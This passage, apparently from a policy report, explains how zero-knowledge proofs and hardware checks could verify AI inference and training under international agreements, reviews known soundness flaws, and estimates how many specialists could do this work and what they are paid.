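The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s that checking someone else's answer *C* is much cheaper. The checker picks a random vector *r* of 4,096 numbers and tests whether

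*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes three matrix-vector products, *Br*, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, which require 3 × 4,096² ≈ 5 × 10⁷ multiplications in total, nearly 1,400 times fewer than computing *AB* directly.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the Prover claims a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (2, 3), *Br* is (28, 38) and *A*(*Br*) is (104, 236), but *Cr* is (104, 239), so the check fails. It would have passed only if the second number in *r* had been zero. When any entry of *C* is wrong, the check misses the error for at most one in *p* random vectors, or about one in two billion in Baby Bear.

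On its own, Freivalds' check is interactive and does not keep the weights private. The Verifier needs all three matrices, one of which contains the secret weights. The Verifier must also choose *r* after the Prover has fixed *C*, because a Prover who knew *r* in advance could pick a false *C* that passes.

To fix the matrices before *r* is known, the Prover commits to them, hashes the commitments together with everything public about the claim, and uses the result as *r*. This is the Fiat–Shamir transform, and it means the Verifier doesn't have to send *r*. But it also lets a cheating Prover try billions of false answers in private until one produces an *r* that passes the check, so a one-in-two-billion chance of accepting a false answer is too high. Designers use larger fields or repeat the check, commonly aiming for odds of about one in 2¹⁰⁰.

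The Verifier must also be able to check the equation without seeing the matrices. The usual tool is the sum-check protocol. Each matrix becomes a polynomial, marked below with a tilde, that agrees with the matrix at its entries but also has values in between. The Verifier picks random points *u* and *v*, and the Prover has to show that

*C̃*(*u*, *v*) = Σ *Ã*(*u*, *w*) · *B̃*(*w*, *v*),

where *w* runs over 4,096 positions, each written as 12 binary digits. In each round, the Prover sends a small quadratic polynomial for one of the digits. The Verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous total, then replaces the digit with a random number. This halves the number of terms, so after 12 rounds only one value of *Ã* and one of *B̃* are left, and the Prover supplies them by opening the commitments. A false total gets through the 12 rounds with a probability of at most 24/*p*.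 Finally, the Prover adds random masks so that neither the messages nor the opened values reveal anything about the weights.

The prover still has to multiply the matrices. But according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving the product with sum-check adds work proportional only to the number of entries, which is why most provers for large models use it.

### Non-linear functions and compression

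Between matrix products, a network applies non-linear functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Proving these functions as additions and multiplications would take a lot of computation. Instead, the two sides agree on a table of all valid inputs and outputs, and a lookup argument proves that every pair the model used is in the table. A number in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, can take only 65,536 values, so a complete table for a function of one such number needs that many rows.

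The Prover then combines the proofs for all the layers and compresses them. One method is recursion, in which a new proof shows that the earlier proofs are valid. The type of commitment also affects the proof's size. When Xia and colleagues proved the same block of a language model with different commitments, the hash-based commitment produced a proof about seven times as large as the elliptic-curve ones did, but proving took a third less time and verification about 60% less. The two types also used different fields, so the commitment may not explain the whole difference.

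### How fast the proofs are now

In 2023, Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues argued in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that zk-SNARKs could make it practical to verify a neural network's output. Daniel Kang, who now leads a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, followed this in 2024 with ZKML, a compiler that turns a model into a proof system. ZKML took about an hour to prove one output of an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. His group's next compiler, *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), produced proofs at least three times smaller than those of specialised protocols and ran up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system.

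Other groups gave up some generality and designed proofs specifically for language models. Speeds are in tokens, the word fragments that these models read and write:

| System | Published | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One A100 |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion | About 1.5 | Server processor |
| DeepProve | 2026 | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | 1.4 | Server processor |
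| zkAgent | 2026 | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion | About 3.3 | Server processor |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | One H100 |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | One H100 |

Xia and colleagues collected the first five speeds, and the last comes from Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. The speeds are not directly comparable because the hardware, security levels and tasks differ. For instance, zkLLM proves that a model processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens in a single pass, while DeepProve covers a whole generated answer. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so its arithmetic per token is closer to that of zkLLM's 13-billion-parameter model than the total parameter counts suggest. Even so, the increase from under 3 tokens a second to 110 in two years is far more than a newer chip can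 explain.

As recently as September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, judged that proofs for leading models still needed research and development because the overhead was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. None of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs. FlashProve has since made the judgement about speed out of date. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

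Proof size and checking time are no longer much of an obstacle. A zkLLM proof is less than 200 kilobytes, and DeepProve's proofs were 13 to 18 megabytes in tests by Xia and colleagues. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports checking times of 1 to 3.7 seconds. Gailly's team also raised the proving speed to 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines.

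A proof can still fail for lack of memory. DeepProve's use of main memory rose from 60 to 260 gigabytes as the prompt grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and Xia and colleagues couldn't get it to run a 7-billion-parameter model. In a run comparable to the published one, they measured a speed of 57 tokens a minute, close to the original 64.

Speed alone can't settle which system is best, because a Verifier can't rely on a proof without knowing what would make it fail. The start-up Attestable, for example, turns matrix products into 8-bit integers, handles non-linear functions in floating point, and produces proofs of about 4 to 8 megabytes, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. But in mid-August it had not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis.

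Some applications could use a faster method with a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the verifier inspects randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model. The guarantee is weaker because the method relies on assumptions about how different models' internal values differ, as well as on cryptography. The method also reveals the values on the inspected paths.

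Whichever system the Prover uses, a proof of inference covers only the outputs that the Prover submits. A state could prove that every answer came from its declared model while training an undeclared one in a different building. Detecting that second model takes other methods, such as network taps, power meters and intelligence gathering.

### Why training is harder to prove

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes training as long-running, often randomised and orders of magnitude more complex than producing an output. Each training step runs the model forwards, works backwards to calculate how every weight should change, and updates the weights. The next step depends on the result, and the proof has to account for all the intermediate values. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory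 in total. The computation fits on a single chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

Early systems were limited to small networks. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* project took about a minute to prove each training update for a network of 10 million parameters. Kaizen, introduced in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), lets the Prover extend the proof after each step without fixing the number of steps in advance. VeriLoRA, published in 2026, works on models of up to 13 billion parameters, but only for a form of fine-tuning that changes just a small add-on to the model. Proving each step takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 250 seconds per step, proving 100,000 steps would take one chip about 290 days.

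Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a more radical design in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They object that earlier systems prove an integer version of the model rather than the floating-point calculation the chips performed. This is acceptable for a single output, but a Verifier of training wants to know whether a particular sequence of operations took place.

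Freivalds' check also does not work in floating point. Calculating the two sides of *A*(*Br*) = *Cr* involves adding numbers in different orders, so the results round differently and the check would reject honest work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead have the auditor pick random entries of *C*, and the Prover proves that each one is exactly what the chip should have calculated. With 4,605 entries, the chance of missing errors that affect at least 1% of the matrix is about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is wrong, this sample has a 0.03% chance of including it, whereas Freivalds' check in exact arithmetic would almost certainly catch it.

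Before training begins, the Prover commits to the model's design, the data and the starting weights. During training, the chips publish Merkle roots of selected intermediate results while network taps independently hash the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks a minority of the steps, and the Prover re-runs only those and proves that the results match both records.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the team estimates that proving a full step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. A mixture of many small challenges and a few complete ones would cost about $326,000, or 0.3% of a $100 million training budget. Making the calculations repeatable adds more overhead, slowing training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on eight H100s with a 7-billion-parameter model. The total overhead would be roughly 2% to 10%, compared with the 500,000-fold overhead that Baker and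 colleagues had reported for existing methods. The proving estimates assume speeds that the team has yet to measure.

The checks take even less work if the Verifier only needs to enforce a limit on training compute. Someone who secretly trains on α times the declared data can't match the undeclared part to the commitment. *Q* random checks catch this with probability 1 − α^(−*Q*), so seven checks would catch a doubling of the data with 99% probability. To detect extra steps, the auditor compares the number of declared steps with the number the taps recorded.

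Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months if researchers make progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in floating point, which nobody has done for a full language model. If it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Chips also make occasional random errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, and a cheat could try to disguise deliberate changes as random errors. The design doesn't yet cover models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, reinforcement learning, or training spread over several data centres, all of which developers of leading models now use. Three years therefore looks optimistic for a system that could verify a state-of-the-art training run.

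*zkLLMPoT* proves that a finished model achieves a claimed score on examples the auditor chooses. It doesn't prove the individual training steps, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations *zkLLMPoT* covers took 131 seconds. The proof could help a customer who doubts a company's claims about quality, but it doesn't reveal how much computing power the company used, which a treaty would probably limit.

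### When a false proof passes

A soundness error lets someone prove a false claim. It is hard to spot because honest proofs still pass and the software runs as fast as before. Ordinary testing mostly checks that correct inputs work, so somebody has to read the mathematics and the code looking for ways to forge a proof.

Blockchains have the longest record of such errors, since a forged proof there can create money. The cryptocurrency Zcash launched in 2016 with a proof system whose public parameters included values that its designers should have left out. Anyone who understood the mistake could have created unlimited counterfeit coins. The flaw came from a published academic paper and went unnoticed for years until Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, discovered it in 2018. The company fixed it that October and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

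The Fiat–Shamir transform is a frequent source of flaws. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a group of vulnerabilities, named Frozen Heart, in several open-source libraries that left public values out of the hash. A Prover could then adjust those values after learning the supposedly random challenge. In April 2025 Solana's developers fixed a similar omission that could have let an attacker mint unlimited amounts of certain confidential tokens. The same year Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the transform can fail even when used correctly. They attacked a standard proof system built from chained sum-checks, the same family as most provers for large models. The attack needs a specially constructed computation, so it doesn't break those provers outright, but a Verifier should be wary of letting the Prover write the description of the computation to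 be proved.

Research code for neural networks also has gaps. Xia and colleagues tested a reworked version of zkLLM's public code and found that it rejected corrupted intermediate values but still accepted the proof after they changed the weights, because it never tied the weights' values to the claim. This matters little in a speed test, but a treaty Verifier who used that code would have learned nothing about which model was running.

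An attack called Hollow-LLM works without a bug. The Prover keeps the architecture and parameter count of a large model but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller one. The proof is valid because the committed model did produce the output, but it doesn't show that the model did a large amount of useful computation.

Anthropic cites formal verification as a reason to trust FlashProve. A computer-checked proof can rule out many coding errors, and AI can increasingly help write one. But the proof covers only the properties someone specified, so Hollow-LLM would pass if none of them required the model to be more than an empty shell.

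### The skills that have to meet in one team

A proof theorist chooses the protocol and calculates the chance that a false claim passes verification. A machine-learning engineer has to find a number format that fits the protocol's finite field without making the model noticeably worse. If they work separately, the theorist may design for numbers the model can't use, or the engineer may allow sums that exceed the field's prime and wrap around.

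Programmers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, then have to make the proof fast. Proofs rely on integer arithmetic, but AI chips get most of their speed from circuits built for low-precision matrix multiplication. *ZKProphet* (2025), a study of proof generation on GPUs, found that the fastest systems usually combine code from several libraries that don't fit together well, so engineers have to join them by hand. TensorZKP, a 2026 system, recasts parts of the proof as matrix products that those circuits can handle, which takes someone who understands both the protocol and the chip.

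Standard optimisations can't replace that understanding. Xia and colleagues applied four plausible improvements to zkLLM, one after another, and the proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. One of them, a well-known method for speeding up elliptic-curve sums, made the proof slower because many of the sums were too small to benefit. The team also found that the rate of integer instructions limited sum-check on their chip. Earlier work had suggested the limit was memory speed, so a programmer who relied on it would have optimised the wrong part.

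Auditors need to know the protocol as well as its designers do, but the designers should not audit it themselves, because they tend to overlook their own assumptions. An auditor of neural-network proofs also has to know enough machine learning to think of something like Hollow-LLM. Most experienced auditors of proof systems learned to audit on blockchains, where neural networks are rare.

The groups with the most visible work on neural networks tend to combine universities and companies:

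| Group | Work |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with researchers from EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and Succinct | FlashProve |
| Attestable | Proofs for Gemma 4 |
| Lagrange Labs, with UIUC, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Yale | DeepProve |
| Daniel Kang's group at UIUC | ZKML, ZKTorch and ZkAudit |
| University of Waterloo | zkLLM and proofs of training for small networks |
| National University of Singapore and partners | zkGPT and TensorZKP |
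| Shenzhen University and partners | VeriLoRA and cost measurements |
| General-Purpose AI Policy Lab and Sorbonne University | Design for verifying large training runs |
| Offchain Labs, City University of New York and the University of Tartu | Cheaper checks by sampling |

Kang's group has worked on auditing as well as speed. In ZkAudit, a company first proves that its committed weights came from its committed data, and auditors can later ask for other facts about the weights or data without seeing either. ZKProof's profile *Daniel Kang* lists auditing machine learning with zero-knowledge proofs as one of his main interests.

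FlashProve has eight authors and DeepProve has ten. StarkWare, Succinct, Lagrange Labs and Offchain Labs became known for blockchain technology, an industry that can pay these specialists well. FlashProve's first author, Roy Rinberg, presented the Harvard prototype for unrepeatable results at the May workshop and is now at Anthropic. Alessandro Chiesa, a co-author from EPFL and StarkWare, has spent much of his career on the theory of succinct proofs and co-wrote the 2014 paper that contained the Zcash flaw.

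## How many people can do this work and how new ones are trained

IFP gives no source for its figure of "barely 50" people in the verification field. The figure probably comes from a remark by IFP's Tim Fist in *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode from after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. Fist said he had no rigorous estimate, but he was fairly sure he had dealt with nearly everyone on the engineering side, and he put their number at "definitely less than 50".

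So the figure of 50 probably began as an upper limit based on one person's contacts. Fist is well placed to know, but his count could easily miss people who have no reason to talk to an American think tank, such as engineers in China and chipmakers' staff who improve attestation without thinking of it as treaty verification. It may also give equal weight to people who work on the subject one day a week and people who work on it full time.

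Milton used a stricter count in August 2026 and estimated that there were about 15 full-time engineers worldwide, spread over fewer than a dozen projects. At most two of them had more than five full-time staff. If those two projects employed six engineers each, they would account for 12 of the 15, leaving three for as many as nine other projects. Much of the field must therefore rely on part-timers, students and people temporarily moved from other work.

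Milton also estimates that total spending so far on technical verification for international agreements is less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5 million. At £150,000 a year per engineer, including overheads, £15 million would pay for 100 years of one engineer's work if none of it were spent on servers. Milton has a reason to stress how small the field is, because his company would gain from more public spending on verification. Still, his count is compatible with Fist's because he includes only full-time engineers. For comparison, about 600 people worked full-time in technical AI safety research as a whole in 2025, according to one estimate.

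### What the workshops show

About 40 people attended the Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. They included independent researchers and people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits. Some work on policy and don't design hardware, so the attendance figure isn't a count of engineers.

The AViD workshop in May drew over 100 researchers and engineers. It took place alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference on computer security, so many specialists could attend at little extra cost. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the talks covered confidential audits of AI models and assurance for business customers as well as international agreements.

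Most of the speakers already had other jobs. Shahin Tajik, who presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of AI hardware, works at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Quintus Kilbourn, who spoke about hardware supply chains, works at Flashbots, a blockchain research company. A hundred people attending for one day amounts to less than half a year of one engineer's time. But the turnout was at least twice Fist's upper limit for the whole field, which suggests that many specialists will come to listen if invited.

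Counting authors on verification papers is even less reliable, because authorship gives little indication of who can build a network tap. The report by Harack and colleagues has 27 authors, but most of the institutions it lists work on governance or policy. Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall also worked on an earlier report, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), so adding up author lists would count them twice.

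### The size of the specialist pool

Fist believes many thousands of people already test whether chips resist tampering or look for ways to extract their keys. There is no census of these workers, so any estimate has to rely on partial measures.

The most visible gatherings of these specialists are academic conferences. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) has run the Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems conference (CHES) since 1999. IACR's *Call for Papers* for 2025 describes participants from universities, industry and government. CHES received slightly more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. IEEE HOST, a symposium on hardware security, draws much the same people, so adding its attendance to that of CHES would count many of them twice. Neither conference reaches engineers whose employers don't let them publish or travel.

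Cryptography is growing too. IACR (2025) reported rising attendance and a record 123 accepted papers at Eurocrypt, one of its main conferences. Registrations for the workshops around Eurocrypt rose from up to 343 in 2023 to up to 442 in 2024, though IACR notes that these figures are based on non-binding preferences given at sign-up. UniBw's *PrivCrypt 2026 @ EUROCRYPT 2026* (2026) reports over 140 registrations for a single workshop in Rome. The workshop covered zero-knowledge proofs, anonymous credentials, post-quantum cryptography and other privacy tools, so the number of registrants who design proof systems was smaller.

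Doctorates in hardware security are hard to count because they don't fit the usual categories. The Taulbee Survey, which collects figures from North American computing departments, lists hardware and security as separate specialties, so a thesis on tamper-resistant chips could appear under either. A thesis from an electrical engineering department might not appear at all.

Delays in product testing point to a shortage of people. NIST, the American standards agency, relies on about twenty accredited laboratories to test products against FIPS 140-3. Makers have often waited more than a year for a certificate, and NIST has acknowledged that submissions have outgrown the people available to handle them. Pressure rose further because certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list in September 2026, which gave makers who sell to the US government a strong reason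 to have products retested. The delays are weaker evidence of a shortage of hardware specialists, because much of the queue consists of software and paperwork, and a tester who checks documentation may never have opened a chip.

Hardware security has an estimated 675 published specialists. The journal that publishes CHES papers prints roughly 100 a year, or 300 in three years. With four or five authors per paper, that makes about 1,350 author credits, or about 675 different people if the average author appears twice. This estimate assumes that half of them work on physical attacks and defences, while the other half work on making cryptography run faster. It also assumes that for each person in the first half, another specialist publishes only elsewhere, which brings the total back to about 675.

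Most specialists never publish, because they work for makers of payment cards, phones or games consoles, for testing laboratories, or for governments. If there are two of them for every published specialist, the pool is

675 × (1 + 2) ≈ 2,000 people.

If there are fifteen, it is

675 × (1 + 15) ≈ 11,000 people.

The estimate depends most on the assumed ratio of unpublished to published specialists, which alone changes it more than fivefold. This assumption is also the hardest to check, because secure-hardware companies don't advertise who protects their products. The estimate is consistent with Fist's "many thousands", but his figure wasn't based on a measurement either.

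Far fewer people could take a job in verification next year. If a third of the pool has enough experience to lead a design or an attack, and one in fifty of those is willing and free to move, between 14 and 72 people are available. The enclosure and guarantee processor for FlexHEG would need roughly 5 to 18 people for three years, based on Petrie and Aarne's figures. If only 14 people are available, a team at the upper end of that range could take all of them and leave nobody to test its work by attacking it.

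The pool of people who work on zero-knowledge proofs is probably smaller. Electric Capital, an investment firm that tracks public blockchain code, counted about 23,600 monthly active developers in late 2024, most of whom write applications. If between 2% and 5% work on proofs, that is about 500 to 1,200 people, and many of them use existing libraries but cannot judge whether the underlying protocol is sound.

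Experienced readers of proofs are already short of time. Members of the programme committee for Crypto 2025 complained that some papers were too long to check thoroughly before the deadline. IACR's board disagreed about what to do, and one director, Bart Preneel, wanted to publish only the part of a paper that reviewers had read. Incomplete review is worrying for AI verification because the Zcash flaw started in a published paper.

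### How someone becomes a specialist

Many people who design or break tamper-resistant hardware start with a doctorate, which takes three or four years in much of Europe and often five or six in the United States. A student can learn the basics with a kit costing a few hundred dollars, which is enough to recover a key from a practice chip by measuring its power use. For the next stages, a laser station for disturbing a chip can cost over $100,000 and an ion beam machine over $1 million, so students depend on a well-equipped university or a company that will let them use its machines.

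Trainees need chips to break, and replacing a rare one may take weeks. After the doctorate, they probably need two or three years of supervised work before an employer would trust them to decide alone whether a product is secure. Specialised training takes about five to nine years in total.

Newcomers can also train at laboratories that test the security of payment cards and passport chips. These laboratories score each successful attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment it took. A new evaluator learns by trying known attacks on unfamiliar products while a senior colleague reviews the scores. This is useful preparation for treaty work, where the parties would have to agree on how much effort a state would spend on cheating. But training newcomers takes up the time of staff the laboratories need for paying customers' evaluations.

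Long production times also slow learning. Fist told the Center for Humane Technology that designers have to settle a change to an AI chip a year before manufacturing starts. It then takes at least another year to make enough of the new chips for them to provide most of the world's AI computing power. An engineer could therefore spend more than two years on one generation before learning how well its protections work once the chips are widely used. A graduate who joined OpenTitan at its launch would have waited seven years to see the chip in a Chromebook.

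Students can get small designs made sooner by sharing a production run with other projects, though the chips still take months to arrive. This option became less dependable when Efabless, an American company that sold cheap shared runs, closed in early 2025. Tiny Tapeout, a teaching project that had used its service, had to find other manufacturers.

The estimate above also gives a rough number of new hardware security researchers per year. If doctoral students lead two-thirds of the CHES papers and each leads two before graduating, about 33 graduate every year. Halving that to exclude work on speed, then doubling it to include people who publish elsewhere, again gives 33. The true number could easily be half or twice as large. But even if one in ten chose AI verification, the field would gain only about three new PhDs a year, and students who started a doctorate today would graduate around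 2030.

Secure firmware work rarely requires a doctorate. An engineer can learn it in three to five years by taking one or two products from first design to release, if senior colleagues review the code. Designing a new zero-knowledge proof protocol usually takes research training, but a strong programmer can learn to write circuits for an existing one within months, on an ordinary computer. In 2025 Mike Rosulek and Fernando Virdia asked IACR to host a free library of teaching materials on cryptography, including materials in languages that have few. IACR's board liked the idea.

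The quickest gains should come from recruiting people in related fields. Someone who builds hardware for high-frequency trading already knows how to process network traffic with almost no delay. To work on a network tap, that person would mainly have to learn how a hostile owner might cheat. GPU programmers who work on proofs already know how to make the chip fast, but they need a cryptographer to tell them which shortcuts are safe. Such recruits could be useful within a year if someone experienced checks their work and they have hardware to test on. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars, possibly more than the whole field has spent so far.

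### Visas, clearances and export rules

Immigration rules limit which specialists a small employer can hire. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new petitions for workers outside the United States to get H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled foreign workers. The charge was to last twelve months unless he extended it. A chipmaker can pay that for one engineer, but it is prohibitive for a nonprofit with five staff. Universities are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas but were not exempt from the charge.

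For the 2026 round, the US government also replaced the random H-1B lottery with one that favours higher-paid workers. This makes it easier to bring in an experienced chip-security engineer on a high salary but harder to keep a new PhD graduate, and a young field that wants to train people needs both.

Immigration rules keep some students from getting this training. In June 2025 a US proclamation barred most new Iranian students from entering the country. Iran has long sent doctoral students in electrical engineering to American universities. In May 2025 the US government also said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students in "critical fields", although Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Britain raised the standard salary threshold for its skilled-worker visa to £41,700 in July 2025. Senior hardware engineers should still earn enough to qualify, but trainees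 might not.

Travel is a problem even for people who don't want to emigrate. IACR's board discussed visa difficulties and political tensions in May 2025 and considered letting authors present without attending in person. About 15 people had registered to attend that year's Eurocrypt remotely. A video link is a reasonable substitute for most cryptographers, but people can't learn to open an enclosure by video.

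IFP wants intelligence agencies to help attack prototypes, but this work can require a security clearance, which the United States generally grants only to its own citizens. In early 2025 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months to get. Cleared specialists may know more about defeating seals and sensors than anyone who publishes, but they often aren't allowed to explain what they found. A government could rely on them to decide whether to trust a device, but the other side would have to rely on its own experts.

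Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as exporting it to that colleague's country, even if both work in the same laboratory in the United States. Published research and open-source designs are mostly exempt, which is another reason for FlexHEG's developers to make their work public. Sharing unpublished chip designs or a manufacturer's internal test results could still require a licence.

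In January 2026 the United States began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. Amodo is building its pilot on H200s, so Chinese engineers who obtained them could in principle repeat its experiments.

### China

After the Berkeley workshop, Cankaya wrote that an AI safety community was emerging in mainland China but that a treaty-oriented verification community was "essentially nonexistent" there. This was an outsider's impression, and he said he was unsure whether Chinese AI companies say little about severe risks because they see things differently or because they are cautious in public.

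The US-China paper published in November 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of his claim, because it shows that at least a few Chinese scholars are working on verification for international agreements. Shih and eleven co-authors, including Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong, discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into claims that someone can check, compare methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could do research that both would trust.

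They belong to a policy community that is older than most verification projects. Lu also contributed to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"), a collection from Tsinghua University (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). According to the collection, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 dialogues on AI and security since October 2019. Its five chapters cover AI safety, cooperation, routes to general AI, military uses and disinformation, and none is about building verification equipment.

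Dong Ting, one of the contributors, has since taken up the technical side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong argues that China and the United States shouldn't wait for political trust before developing ways to check each other. Dong wants scientists from both countries, along with Europeans, Singaporeans and others, to treat verifiable safety as a shared project, and mentions tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights. Dong says the work is at an early stage, and invites engineers to join it but doesn't show that any have.

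China has people with these skills. Researchers at Shenzhen University helped develop VeriLoRA, a system for proving that a model was fine-tuned correctly. China also certifies cryptographic hardware under its own four-level standard, which draws on the same international standard as FIPS 140-3. Certification requires designers who can build protected modules and laboratories that can test them.

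Cankaya seems to be wrong about policy scholars but may still be right about engineers. A shortage of Chinese engineers would matter outside China too, because Beijing is unlikely to accept a device that only Western specialists have examined. Bucknall and colleagues considered verification well suited to cooperation between rivals, but that cooperation requires qualified people on both sides. A Western project can't make up for the shortage by recruiting more Western engineers, or by hiring Chinese ones, because Beijing would no longer regard them as its own.

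### Few people, or few asked?

For most of the skills in demand, the evidence suggests that qualified people exist but the field has not recruited them. Even the low estimate of 2,000 hardware security specialists is more than 100 times Milton's count of full-time engineers. Many specialists came when AViD met next to a conference they already attended. There have also been few jobs to apply for. The AViD organisers named three employers hiring people to build prototypes: Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND.

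Amodo traces the field to a 2020 paper, published a month before GPT-3 came out, in which researchers from OpenAI, Google, Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere called for experts in security, hardware and cryptography to help make AI development verifiable. Six years later, about 15 engineers do this work full time. Specialists who agreed with the paper would have had almost nowhere to do it.

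The case for a real shortage is strongest among the most skilled specialists. Only IBM and Private Machines sold devices with a FIPS Level 4 rating in April 2025, so few engineers can have built an enclosure to that standard, and none has built one for an AI server. People who can attack hardware as well as a state could are rare, and many of them probably work for governments. Auditors who know both cryptography and machine learning are also scarce, as are formal-verification experts. Training people for these roles takes more than a year or two, so advertising more jobs won't add many of them in that time.

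The shortage also gets worse as a project advances. Early prototypes need FPGA, firmware and networking engineers, whom employers can hire from other industries. Once a prototype works, the project needs people who can break it, and every serious project will want the same people. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, speaking on the podcast with Fist, thought hardening these mechanisms against a determined adversary was well over a year away.

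Hiring records would help show how far each explanation holds. If Amodo, Lucid and RAND fill their engineering posts quickly with experienced people, the field has mainly lacked jobs. If good candidates apply but turn down offers, pay or location may be the problem. If a well-paid post for a tamper-resistance or proof-auditing specialist stays empty for a year, probably too few people can do the work.

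## Pay and competition from chipmakers, cloud firms, AI companies and blockchain

Specialists may turn down jobs in AI verification because they have better offers. Chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers compete for people who can write secure boot code or attack a chip, and blockchain companies want people who can design proof systems. Most of these employers offer shares as well as a salary, and some blockchain companies offer tokens, which are units of a cryptocurrency they have created. Salaries are easy to compare because several American states require employers to publish them in job adverts, but the value of shares and tokens depends on later prices.

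### Advertised salaries

One of the best-paid jobs is OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, which requires at least ten years' experience. The architect will help design secure chips with outside manufacturers and set up protected computing on GPUs. OpenAI offers the same maximum salary for its *Offensive Security Engineer, Hardware* (2025), who must be able to attack hardware, and somewhat less for its *Systems Software Engineer*, who works on security software for the hardware OpenAI is developing itself.

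Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security* covers secure boot and attestation across the company's servers, which is very close to the firmware work a verification device needs. In July 2026 Anthropic also advertised for someone to attack those systems. The ad, *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security*, lists fault injection and side-channel analysis among the preferred skills, and a red team for a treaty device would need both.

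Chipmakers and cloud companies want similar people. NVIDIA's *Senior Security Architect* (2026) designs the root of trust for its processors, and the company offers the same salaries to researchers who attack its hardware. AMD, its main rival, has a comparable post, *Senior SoC Security Architect*. Microsoft's *Principal Security Engineer* writes firmware for roots of trust and cryptographic modules. Google's *Security Engineer, Silicon* reviews chip designs for its data centres, and its *Senior Software Engineer, Hardware Security* develops protected environments for running code. Amazon is the only one of these cloud employers to list experience with tamper resistance as an advantage, in its advert for a *Security Engineer, Platform Security (Firmware, Hardware, Virtualization), AWS Security*.

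Blockchain jobs for cryptographers include Succinct's *Senior ZKP Engineer*, which involves improving a general-purpose prover used on blockchains, and RareSkills' *Applied ZK Engineer*, at a company that wants to bring financial institutions onto Ethereum.

| Employer | Work | Base salary | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hardware security architecture | $293,000–$490,000 | Equity |
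| OpenAI | Attacking hardware | $325,000–$490,000 | Equity, possible bonus |
| OpenAI | Security software for its own hardware | $230,000–$385,000 | Equity |
| Anthropic | Secure boot and attestation | $405,000 | Equity |
| Anthropic | Attacking firmware and hardware | $320,000–$405,000 | Equity |
| NVIDIA | Root-of-trust architecture, two grades | $184,000–$356,500 | Equity |
| Microsoft | Root-of-trust firmware | $142,800–$274,800, or up to $304,200 in San Francisco and New York | Equity |
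| Google | Senior hardware security | $174,000–$252,000 | Bonus and equity |
| Google | Security reviews of chips | $141,000–$202,000 | Bonus and equity |
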